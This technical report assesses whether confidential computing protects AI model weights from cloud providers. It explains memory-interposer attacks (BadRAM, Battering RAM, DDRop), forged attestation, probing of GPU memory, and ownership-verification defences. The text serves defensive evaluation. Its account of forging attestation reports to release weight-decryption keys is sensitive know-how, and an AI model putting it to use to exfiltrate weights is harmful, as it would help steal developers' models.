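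Precautions are harder to judge. Rerunning the TEE.fail attack against a loader that mixes new random values into its keys at every write would show whether customers can protect their own keys. Customers couldn't protect Intel's attestation key this way, because only Intel can rewrite the programs that use it.

The most convincing evidence would be a full rehearsal of an attack. A developer would set up a rack as it does for a real model, with the same key service and list of permitted chips, but load a dummy model of the same size. A skilled team would then have a few months to extract the dummy weights, using everything a provider has, including control of the kernel, access to the building and spare servers to practise on. The developer wouldn't risk anything valuable, and the time and money the team spent would be worth publishing even if the team failed.

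## Whether memory encryption survives a device that alters memory traffic

An attacker who can change the traffic on the memory bus, rather than only listen to it, has an easier job in one respect, because they don't need to work out what any ciphertext means. It can be enough to return old or altered ciphertext to the processor, which will decrypt it as if it were current.

Processors could detect altered memory traffic by checking integrity (whether anyone has altered the data) and freshness (whether the data is the latest version). The protected servers that cloud companies rent out today don't check freshness in main memory, and by default they don't check integrity with cryptography.

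### Two addresses for one cell

A memory module with four cells needs only two binary digits to number them: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the processor's settings describe a module with eight cells, the processor sends three-digit addresses and the module ignores the first digit. Addresses 001 and 101 then lead to the same cell, an effect engineers call aliasing.

A protected virtual machine uses address 001 to store the number of password guesses a user has left. The number starts at 3, which the processor encrypts as, say, K7. The hypervisor has no permission to write to 001. But address 101 reaches the same memory cell, and the processor records it as a separate cell that belongs to the hypervisor. An administrator can therefore read K7 through 101 and save it.

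The user guesses wrong, so the virtual machine changes the number to 2, which the processor encrypts as Q4. The administrator then writes K7 back through 101. When the virtual machine next reads 001, the processor decrypts K7 with the right key and address and gets 3. Nothing looks wrong, because the processor itself produced K7 for that address. This is a replay attack, and the administrator can repeat it to allow unlimited guesses.

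The administrator could also write made-up ciphertext, such as B2, through 101. The processor would decrypt it to a meaningless number, which the virtual machine would then use. An integrity check would catch B2, but only a freshness check would catch K7.

### BadRAM changed a module's description of itself

Memory modules carry a small SPD chip that stores the module's size and timing. The server's firmware reads this chip at start-up to set up the memory. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, manufacturers have used this technique for around 30 years and often implement it insecurely.

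In *BadRAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues describe an attack they first published in December 2024. They rewrote a memory module's SPD chip to report a larger size than the module really had, so that pairs of addresses such as 001 and 101 became aliases for the same memory location. The equipment cost about $10, and the chip's contacts are exposed on the module. An attacker needs access to the module only once, and the rest of the attack runs in software. A technician could also bring a replacement module whose chip an accomplice had already rewritten, and it would look like any other spare part.

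The team used the aliases to forge attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. While the Secure Processor assembles a virtual machine, it keeps an encrypted fingerprint of the starting software in main memory. The attacker starts the customer's genuine virtual machine and saves its encrypted fingerprint, then starts an altered virtual machine and overwrites its fingerprint with the saved one. AMD's chip then signs a report for the altered machine that contains the genuine machine's fingerprint. If the customer is an AI developer, its key service will accept the report and send the weights key to software that the provider controls.

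The attack didn't work on Intel's TDX or the server version of SGX, because Intel had prepared for aliases. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes two precautions. First, trusted firmware checks at start-up that writing to one protected address doesn't overwrite the data at another. Second, the extra bit that marks each protected line of memory also works through an alias, so ordinary software can't use an alias to read the ciphertext. If protected software reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

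AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that looks for memory aliases at start-up. This stops the $10 version of the attack, because the false memory size is already in place when the firmware checks. But De Meulemeester and colleagues questioned all such checks because memory can change after they finish.

### Battering RAM waited until after the check

In 2025 members of the same team built an interposer that does this, called Battering RAM. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, puts its cost at under 50 euros. The device passes every address through unchanged while the server starts, so the firmware finds no aliases. Later, on the attacker's command, it starts altering addresses on their way to the module. In the small example, the module would really have eight cells and would pass the check. The interposer would then hold the first digit at 0, so 101 would lead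 to 001.

On SEV-SNP, the device got past AMD's new check and made forged attestation possible again. The result was worse on the server version of SGX. Intel acknowledges that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to protected memory, and that an attacker could use the method against SGX's attestation keys.

Server SGX is especially exposed because it encrypts all protected programs with the same key, as Johnson and colleagues explain. An attacker can save the ciphertext of a victim's data, wait until the operating system assigns the same address to the attacker's own protected program, and replay the ciphertext there. The processor will then decrypt it for the attacker's program. The extra bit doesn't help, because both programs are protected. Johnson and colleagues recognized that an alias between two protected addresses would be dangerous, but wrote that they could not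 add hardware to detect one while the server was running, so they relied on the check at start-up.

The attacker has to open the server once to install the interposer, which then stays there. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the problem, and they have published everything needed to build the interposer.

Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory, so it did not affect servers with TDX or AMD's newer servers, which use DDR5. Intel recommended an optional integrity mode as extra protection and listed its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as having it. Those processors also use DDR5, so the recommendation did not help owners of the servers that the researchers had attacked.

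### DDRop made writes disappear

DDR5 blocked active attacks for about a year because it sends commands and addresses in a new format that makes Battering RAM's method impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop, an attack that stops data from reaching memory without changing addresses. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

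DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors. If a module finds an error, it discards the command and sends an alert on a separate wire. The DDRop board causes an error when the processor tries to write, then blocks the alert, so the write is lost without the processor detecting it. In the password example, the virtual machine would change the number from 3 to 2, but K7 would stay in the cell. The attacker wouldn't need an alias or a saved copy.

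The parts for each device cost $159 in a batch of ten, and fitting one takes minutes. After that the attacker needs only control of the server's software, so a technician could carry out the attack with an administrator's help but not alone. De Meulemeester and colleagues also suggest that someone could plant a device while the server was in transit to the data centre, or that a government could compel access to the hardware.

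Their strongest results were against TDX. Each protected virtual machine has page tables, which are lists that translate its own addresses into physical ones. Intel's TDX module manages these tables and encrypts them with that virtual machine's key. When it adds a page to a table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The researchers arranged for the page to already contain their own entries, then dropped the writes that should have erased them. This step worked every time and let their virtual machine reach any physical address in the server.

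In one attack, on TDX's default mode, the researchers used the device to overwrite part of another virtual machine's settings, including the one that controls debugging. They didn't have the victim's key, so the new settings decrypted to random bits. Each attempt therefore had a 50% chance of turning debugging on, and it would take two attempts on average. The hypervisor then used TDX's own debugging commands to copy the victim's memory in readable form, and the researchers restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and its attestation showed nothing unusual. If the victim had been loading a model, the copy could have included the weights or the key to decrypt them.

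The second method forges attestation, as BadRAM did on AMD's chips. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a back door and overwrites its fingerprint with the fingerprint of a trusted one. This is easier than attacking someone else's machine, because the fingerprint is encrypted with a key that belongs to the attacker's own virtual machine. The processor then signs a valid report containing the false fingerprint. Unlike the reading attack, this one works even when Intel's optional integrity mode is on.

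DDRop can also make virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP keep using old data, but the researchers' most complete demonstrations are on TDX.

| Attack | Cost of parts | Physical access | Effect on Intel servers | Effect on SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | Once, to rewrite a chip on a module | None on server SGX or TDX | Forged attestation, until AMD added a start-up check |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Once, to fit a device that stays in place | Reading and writing of SGX memory, with TDX unaffected | Forged attestation despite the check |
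| DDRop | $159 | A few minutes, to fit a device that stays in place | On TDX, reading of protected memory in the default mode and forged attestation in both modes | Virtual machines use old data |

Forged attestation is probably the most useful result in the table for someone who wants model weights. TEE.fail, the listening attack on DDR5, also produced forged reports, but only after extracting a signing key from a recording. The SEV-SNP and TDX forgeries in the table don't require the key, because a genuine processor signs the false report. As with TEE.fail, the provider can run the attack on a server in its own workshop unless the developer accepts reports only from particular machines.

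### How a tree of counters stops replay

The first version of Intel's SGX, sold mainly in desktop and laptop processors, had a good defence against replay. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) describes this defence as a tree of counters that track which version of the data is current.

Each 64-byte line of memory has a counter that goes up whenever the processor writes to that line. The processor also computes a tag, a short code that depends on the data, the address, the counter and a secret key. Suppose the processor writes the value K7 to a line when the counter is at 1, then replaces it with Q4 when the counter is at 2. If an attacker puts back K7 and its old tag, the processor recomputes the tag using 2 as the counter, gets a different result and detects the attack.

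The difficulty is where to keep the counters. Even 512 megabytes of memory contains more than eight million lines, and that many counters would take up far too much space on the chip. But if the counters are in DRAM, an attacker can put back the old counter as well as the old data and tag.

The processor therefore protects the counters the same way it protects the data. It gives each group of eight counters a tag and a counter of its own, one level up. It then groups those counters in eights, and so on, until few enough are left to fit inside the chip. To replay K7, an attacker would have to restore the old value of every counter above it, including the top one, which is inside the chip and out of reach. Dropping writes wouldn't work either, because the counter inside the chip would still have gone up.

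This is also why BadRAM only partly succeeded against the old version of SGX. An attacker could read ciphertext through an alias and so see when data changed, but couldn't replace the ciphertext without the processor detecting it.

### Why Intel gave up the tree

Protecting a whole server this way takes a lot of memory. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte line adds one eighth, or 12.5%. If each counter also takes 8 bytes, the first level of counters adds another eighth, the next level a sixty-fourth, and so on, for about 14.3% across all levels. The total is then close to 27%.

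| Memory to protect | Tags | Counters | Total extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MB (the limit on the desktop version) | 64 MB | 73 MB | 137 MB |
| 16 GB (the weights of Llama 3.1 8B) | 2 GB | 2.3 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 1 TB (about the limit on servers) | 125 GB | 143 GB | 268 GB |

A provider would have to buy about 268 gigabytes of DRAM for each protected terabyte and couldn't rent any of it to customers.

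The tree also slows the server down. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, takes four more levels. When the processor needs a line that isn't in its caches, it may therefore have to fetch four more sets of counters from DRAM before it can trust the data. Intel could have kept more counters on the chip instead, but their storage would have had to grow about 2,000 times.

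In the 2020 performance study, scientific programs ran between 1.2 and 126 times slower in SGX than without protection. The worst of these figures overstate the tree's effect on speed, because SGX then had very little protected memory and larger programs had to keep moving data in and out of it. There is no reason to expect a slowdown of 126 times from a tree that covered all of a server's memory, but it would still add traffic to the memory bus, which often limits a program's speed.

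Intel removed the tree from server processors, which left only a small delay for encryption each time the processor used memory. Johnson and colleagues' comparison of the two designs shows that the old one had integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks and the new one lacks it. They also noticed that the tree had been stopping some software attacks, including one that changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't last. Intel had to block those attacks in other ways, such as locking the memory settings before SGX is turned on. DDRop produces much the same effect with a circuit board, which no setting can block.

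Intel did keep replay protection on the links between processors in the same server. It adds much less overhead there than it would for memory, because the processor at each end can count the messages it sends and receives. An ordinary memory module only stores what arrives and can't keep such a count.

### What Intel's integrity mode adds

After Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional mode called Total Memory Encryption–Multi-Key with integrity. It is a compromise that gives each 64-byte line a 28-bit tag but no counter. The processor computes the tag from the line's ciphertext, a number that depends on the address and the virtual machine's key, the bit that marks protected data, and a separate secret key.

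This catches several kinds of tampering. In the password example, the invented ciphertext B2 would almost certainly have the wrong tag. Ciphertext copied from another address or virtual machine would also fail the check. An attacker can't safely keep guessing tags, because the processor shuts TDX down if the TDX module itself reads a line that fails the check.

The tags also add less overhead than a tree. According to Intel, they take up no ordinary memory and need no extra traffic because they share space with the error-correcting codes. But they leave less room for those codes, which makes the server less reliable. A provider with thousands of servers therefore has a reason to leave the mode off, and a customer may have to ask for it.

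The tags still can't stop replay, because K7's old tag remains valid for K7. If DDRop drops a write, the old line and its matching tag both stay in memory. A longer tag wouldn't help, because the attacker isn't guessing it. By October 2025, Fortanix, a confidential computing company, had told Intel about a possible replay attack with an interposer.

The mode is still worth having because it blocks DDRop's method of reading another customer's virtual machine. But a provider can get around it by starting its own virtual machine, forging the fingerprint and asking the developer for the key.

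### Whether newer processors will fix it

No server processor that Intel, AMD or Arm has announced appears to bring back full protection for ordinary memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that Arm's and AMD's designs for confidential virtual machines encrypt memory without providing integrity or freshness, and that all three companies have abandoned the stronger cryptography.

Protecting only the page tables and a virtual machine's settings with an integrity tree might be a practical partial remedy. DDRop's most serious results came from tampering with these, and they are small compared with the data they control. With an 8-byte entry for each four-kilobyte page, the main page tables for a terabyte of memory take about two gigabytes, and a tree over them would need roughly half a gigabyte more. Chip makers would have to redesign the memory controller, and the customer's own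 data would remain open to replay, so an attacker could still reset the password counter.

The other remedy that De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, where there is no socket for an interposer. They point out that this is inflexible and limits how much memory a server can have. Server owners could no longer add modules or replace a faulty one. AI accelerators already work this way because they need faster memory than removable modules can provide.

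## Whether model weights in accelerator memory are harder to reach

The published attacks on protected servers target main memory, but model weights only pass through it while a server is loading them. The weights then stay in HBM, the stacked memory inside the accelerator's package, which has no socket for an interposer. A provider's team would have to tap wires inside the package or get the weights another way.

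### Tapping wires inside the package

In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, the processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wires between them. The 80-gigabyte version has five stacks and 5,120 data wires, each carrying about 5.2 billion bits per second at the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The recorder in TEE.fail only had to follow one DDR5 channel, whose 32 data wires ran to a connector. The contacts under an H100 memory stack are about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, and the stack covers them.

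Cold-boot attacks don't transfer well to HBM because pulling a stack off breaks its connections. Nvidia's 2023 white paper on the H100 also describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory after a reset until the firmware has wiped it.

An attacker who wants to read HBM directly has to remove the package's protective material and put probes on the wiring. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100's protections, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe this as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They didn't attempt it, so this is an engineering judgement.

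The cost of broken chips alone wouldn't stop a well-funded team. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so ruining twenty in practice runs would cost about $600,000. Ending up with a working accelerator is harder, because the team has to open the package, attach the probes, put the accelerator back in a server and keep it running while a developer loads a real model. Attestation probably wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the chip would still have its own key and the correct firmware.

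If the weights in HBM are unencrypted, the team, unlike someone tapping an encrypted memory bus, wouldn't need to record every wire at once. It could record a few, move the probes and record a few more, because the weights don't change and the GPU reads them again for every token. It would still have to make thousands of clean contacts without breaking anything.

Researchers have read data from inside other chips. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had read data inside an Infineon security chip by dissolving its casing with acid and touching its wires with fine needles. The work took him months. In 2017 researchers in Berlin used an infrared laser to read decrypted data through the back of a Xilinx programmable chip, in less than ten working days. The back of a data-centre GPU's silicon also faces upwards, under the cooler. But the GPU's circuits are far denser than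 the Xilinx chip's, so a laser spot would cover many of them at once. An H100 that draws up to 700 watts also can't run for long with its cooler off.

Some physical attacks don't require opening the chip's package. In 2021, researchers in Berlin bypassed the start-up protections of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other embedded systems, by briefly disturbing its supply voltage.

None of these experiments read the memory of a data-centre GPU. They recovered much smaller secrets, which suggests that a small secret in the GPU would be a more practical target than gigabytes of weights. Each H100 contains a secret from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports, and a team that extracted this secret could impersonate the GPU.

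### What Nvidia's confidential mode protects

The accelerator package is an obstacle only if the attacker can't read the memory through software. On an ordinary GPU server, the host can copy the contents of HBM over PCIe. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the time at about 45 seconds for a 48-gigabyte model.

Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode with Hopper to close this route. The mode extends a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor to include the GPU. When the GPU restarts in this mode, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, wipes its memory, and puts a firewall between the protected part of that memory and the rest of the server. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then set up secret keys using a method that doesn't reveal them to someone who copies the messages.

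Before running any program, the customer's software checks an attestation report from the GPU, much as it would check one from an AMD or Intel processor. Nvidia publishes the correct measurements.

The virtual machine then encrypts the weights in pieces and puts each piece in a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe and decrypts it into protected HBM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends keep a count of messages and use it in the encryption. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext each time, and an old message fails its check because the count has changed. As a result, a PCIe interposer can't build a dictionary of repeated ciphertext or replay old data.

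Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally controls an H100. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. They couldn't establish what all of the registers that still returned non-zero values do, because Nvidia doesn't document them publicly.

Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 encrypts the contents of certain commands but leaves some of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. A hostile host could change that data and perhaps make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. None of this exposed weights. However, programs send their own data to the GPU through Nvidia's CUDA software, and because much of that software is closed source, the researchers could not determine whether this route is secure.

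According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and restricts the server's management controller to basic health readings. They don't discuss the separate test connections that the HBM standard provides for checking memory stacks after assembly. If those still work on finished accelerators, they might be an easier way to reach the data than needles.

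One of Nvidia's stated goals is that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". Its encryption covers PCIe, but it relies on the host processor to protect DDR memory, and AMD and Intel both treat the published interposer attacks as out of scope. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which Gu and colleagues take to include opening the package.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

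The H100 doesn't encrypt HBM, but accounts differ on its successor, Blackwell. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell's B100 introduces HBM encryption. Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode on both generations controls access to HBM but leaves the contents unencrypted. Neither group tested a Blackwell chip. Chrapek and colleagues couldn't find a cloud company offering a B100 in confidential mode, and Jain and colleagues relied on earlier work by Gu and colleagues, who used H100s.

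Nvidia's documents support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe new encryption in Blackwell for PCIe and for NVLink, the fast link between Nvidia's GPUs, but none for HBM. They mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but Nvidia used the same words in its 2023 white paper on the H100, so the phrase probably doesn't refer to new HBM encryption in Blackwell.

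According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. The entry for the B200, whose HBM is inside the package, is otherwise almost identical but doesn't mention this encryption. Nvidia apparently encrypts memory traffic only if someone could reach the wires, and otherwise relies on the package to protect it.

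Asad and Grunseid (2026) claim in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But their list of what a B200 encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and NVLink traffic. So Blackwell's GPU memory (HBM) is very probably unencrypted, and someone who got probes onto the right wires could read the weights directly.

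### Links between GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU protected mode encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could read the NVLink traffic. The respondent adds that a suitable analyser would be hard to obtain, and that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice.

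A recorder on NVLink would mostly collect data computed from users' prompts, because each GPU normally keeps its share of the weights in its own memory. It could also capture weights if one GPU received them first and passed them to the others.

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but customers had to wait to use them. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs, but according to Nvidia's release notes that month, a confidential virtual machine could still use only one Blackwell GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption.

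Nvidia says the chips for its next generation, Vera Rubin, are in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that form a single protected domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data on every bus. Nvidia also promises to protect GPU memory, but this could mean encryption or just the access controls that Hopper already has.

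| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | AMD or Intel | AMD or Intel | Nvidia's Vera |
| Link between host and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |
| HBM | Unencrypted | Very probably unencrypted | Unclear |

The change of host processor could matter more than the larger domain. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that each Vera processor has 1.5 terabytes of main memory. This memory is on removable modules, so an attacker could again fit an interposer. Whether the interposer could do harm depends on how Vera encrypts the memory and whether it checks for old data.

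Nvidia's confidential mode can protect data within a rack, but Jain and colleagues point out that models spread over several racks also send data across ordinary networks, which the mode doesn't encrypt.

### What the protection costs

Jain and colleagues believe that most models run without confidential computing, partly because it slows them down by about 10 to 20%. The slowdown is much smaller in newer measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

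NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on B300 GPUs running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The average loss across the 14 settings was about 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which only two settings reached.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured a loss of about 1.5% when four B200s served a model with 229 billion weights, and about 3% with eight. But the loss was 30 to 40% when they didn't adjust the serving software for confidential mode.

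Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending the GPU many small commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it goes through an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and had the GPU replay it, the slowdown fell to about 4%. Training on eight GPUs still slowed by 10 to 13%, because GPUs exchange a lot of data over encrypted NVLink during training.

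Loading a model is slower too. A single processor core encrypts the data for each GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.6 seconds instead of a quarter of a second. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days.

Nvidia and Confidential.ai both have a commercial interest in reporting low performance losses, but Chrapek and colleagues at the university ETH Zurich measured similar losses of 4 to 8% on an H100. Performance is no longer a strong reason for developers serving models on recent Nvidia hardware to leave the protection off.

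### A genuine GPU in the wrong computer

Nvidia's GPU can't protect model weights from the provider by itself. The developer sends the key to the encrypted weights to a confidential virtual machine on the host processor. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode, but the developer has to rely on the host processor's report to find out what software is using that GPU.

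Chuang and colleagues exploited this in TEE.fail. They had already extracted an Intel key that let them forge TDX reports. They then attacked programs built with dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications inside TDX. Alongside the forged TDX report, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

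Requiring the GPU's report to include a fresh random number wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker can forward the number to the distant GPU, which will put it in a new, genuine report.

A provider could therefore combine a borrowed GPU report with a forged TDX report and get the weights key from the developer's key service without reading HBM. This would be far easier than probing thousands of wires inside a package. TEE.fail and DDRop have both produced forged TDX reports.

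One way to avoid the weak host is to send the key straight to the accelerator. In 2024 researchers at Huawei proposed such a design, Ascend-CC, for the company's Ascend accelerators. The model's owner encrypts the model so that only the accelerator can decrypt it, and the host handles only ciphertext. The researchers reported little slowdown in tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3. A forged Intel or AMD report would be useless against such a system. But the owner would have to trust Huawei's chip and its keys completely, and an attacker would have more reason to target the accelerator itself.

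### Accelerators that the provider designs

Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium chips also have HBM inside the package, so reading it with probes should be about as hard as on an Nvidia GPU. Google and AWS publish much less than Nvidia does about the protections around it. AWS relies on its Nitro System and promises that its staff have no way to reach data on Trainium. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside what it calls enclaves, and said that not even Google could see users' data. That promise covers what users send to Google's own models, not another developer's weights.

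Better documentation would only partly help, because the provider also designs the chip. When an Nvidia GPU in an Amazon data centre signs a report, Nvidia is vouching for a chip that Amazon holds, whereas the provider of a Trainium or TPU chip does both. A team at the provider with executive backing might get a signing key from colleagues, or have them approve firmware that copies weights, without physically tampering with the chip package. A developer that uses these accelerators is therefore trusting the provider's internal controls, even if the chips have excellent encryption.

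### Scrambling the weights

CloakLM is meant to make a stolen copy of accelerator memory useless, and it needs no special hardware. Serving software normally puts a model's weights in long continuous stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, so a thief can reassemble them from a raw copy fairly easily. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pages. The GPU's page tables record where everything is, so the model works as before. CloakLM also fills spare PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying memory over that link.

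Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copied memory, with and without this defence. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without it, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Scattering the pages caused no measurable slowdown once the model was loaded.

The result depends on a simple attacker who tries different page orders until the model gives a known correct answer. Even 64 megabytes takes up 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. But the weights on each page are still readable, so a better attacker could look for pages whose numbers fit together. GPUs also normally keep their page tables in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory may include the information needed to put the pages back in order.

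CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a provider that controls them. Jain and colleagues accept that anyone who can read the page tables will defeat it, and they aim only to make theft harder. Their tests used L40S cards, which have ordinary graphics memory chips instead of HBM, and they simulated the PCIe recorder in software. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that would matter little to a provider that has the machine for years.

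### Experiments on packages and key services

Nvidia could end the argument over HBM encryption by stating which of its accelerators encrypt HBM. Testing the package's physical protection would require a laboratory that specialises in examining failed chips. A developer could give the laboratory twenty accelerators and a working server, load a dummy model in confidential mode, and ask the laboratory to recover one gigabyte of the weights. If it succeeded, the weeks taken and accelerators ruined would measure how much protection the package gives. If it failed after a year with a generous budget, developers could reasonably treat HBM as out of reach for most corporate teams, though perhaps not for a state.

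Testing a key service against a borrowed GPU report would be much cheaper and is more urgent. Researchers could send a developer's real key service a forged host report and a genuine report from a GPU in another building, then see whether it releases the key for a dummy model. They should repeat the test on Vera Rubin, where Nvidia makes both chips and could have the processor and the GPU attest to each other. If the service withheld the key even when the researchers signed the forged report with a stolen host signing key, a provider would have much more reason to attack the GPU package.

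## Whether a customer can tell who holds the machine

These physical attacks require access to a server's hardware, so a customer would like to know who can get it. An attestation report identifies the chip and the software that started on it, but contains nothing about the building or the people who work there. A server can produce a valid report whether it is in a guarded data centre or a thief's garage.

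*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone could download the firmware, run it on their own server with Intel's TDX, and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

Suppose criminals have copied an AI developer's encrypted weights file from cloud storage. They buy a genuine Intel server, extract its attestation key as in TEE.fail, and send the developer's key service a forged report. If the service accepts the report, they get the key that decrypts the weights without going near the data centre.

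To stop them, the key service also has to check whose machine it is dealing with. Intel suggested this in October 2025, noting that owners can show which platforms they control. Most methods rely on each processor's unique identifier, which a customer can read from the attestation report or the chip maker's certificates.

### Lists and certificates for individual processors

Google now publishes a registry of its TDX servers, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to use it. The customer takes the processor's identifier from the Intel certificate that comes with the attestation report and looks it up in the registry. If the processor is Google's, the registry returns the server's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also writes the customer's project and virtual machine numbers into the report, so a report from another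 customer's machine won't pass.

The lookup takes a single web request. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has already built it into its verification software.

The registry stops the criminals even though they have a stolen Intel key. Intel's certificate for that key contains the identifier of the processor it came from, so every report they forge with it can be traced to their own processor, which isn't on Google's list.

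Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, and names Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. These are certificates in which a server's owner links its own name to the processor's identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft standard for them. The owner, or another company on its behalf, signs the certificates rather than Intel, and the customer has to decide separately whether to trust the signer.

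By default, Intel's software makes the certificates valid for five years, and the draft has no way to cancel a single certificate. An owner who sells a server can reset it to factory settings, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old certificate useless. Intel has only started to release the software. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, the first version of the tool extracts the identifiers. No large cloud company appears to be issuing the certificates yet.

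*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026 by a researcher at the Japanese company Acompany, extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors. Any organisation, such as a bank with its own servers, can act as the signer and can cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's chips. TEE Anchor is still a prototype, and the Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

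Some providers already had their own methods. AMD can certify a signing key for a registered cloud company to use in place of the chip's usual key. Microsoft certifies a key for each confidential virtual machine in Azure, and AWS signs Nitro's attestation documents itself.

### Evidence from a second chip

*Proof of Cloud*, from October 2025, uses a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. This is a small security chip in the server that records fingerprints of the software as the server starts, and signs them. The provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres. For a customer who rents a whole physical server, the check works as follows:

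1. As the server starts, an Intel feature records the hypervisor's fingerprint in the TPM.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while that fingerprint is correct.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the key in its TDX report.
4. The customer gets the TDX report and a TPM statement signed with the key. They check that both include the same new random number, that the software fingerprints agree, and that the certificates lead back to Intel and the provider.

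An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and present a TPM statement from a rented cloud server, but the check would fail because the statement would have the wrong key. Unlike a list of processors, this method also gives the customer evidence about the hypervisor, which helps against software attacks.

The check takes about 0.6 seconds, and TPMs account for much of that. It also needs a lot of cooperation from the provider. At the time of the paper, Google was the only large cloud company the researchers found that offered everything the check needs for both rented virtual machines and whole servers. AMD's chips lacked some of the measurements the check relies on.

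The researchers proved that an attacker can't succeed by relaying statements between machines, but their proof assumes that nobody can forge a TDX report. TEE.fail breaks that assumption. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent a real cloud server, get a TPM statement from it, and write the matching key fingerprint into a forged report. A customer who uses this method would therefore still need to check that the processor's identifier belongs to the provider.

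| Method | Who signs or publishes | What the customer learns | Extra cost of a check | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
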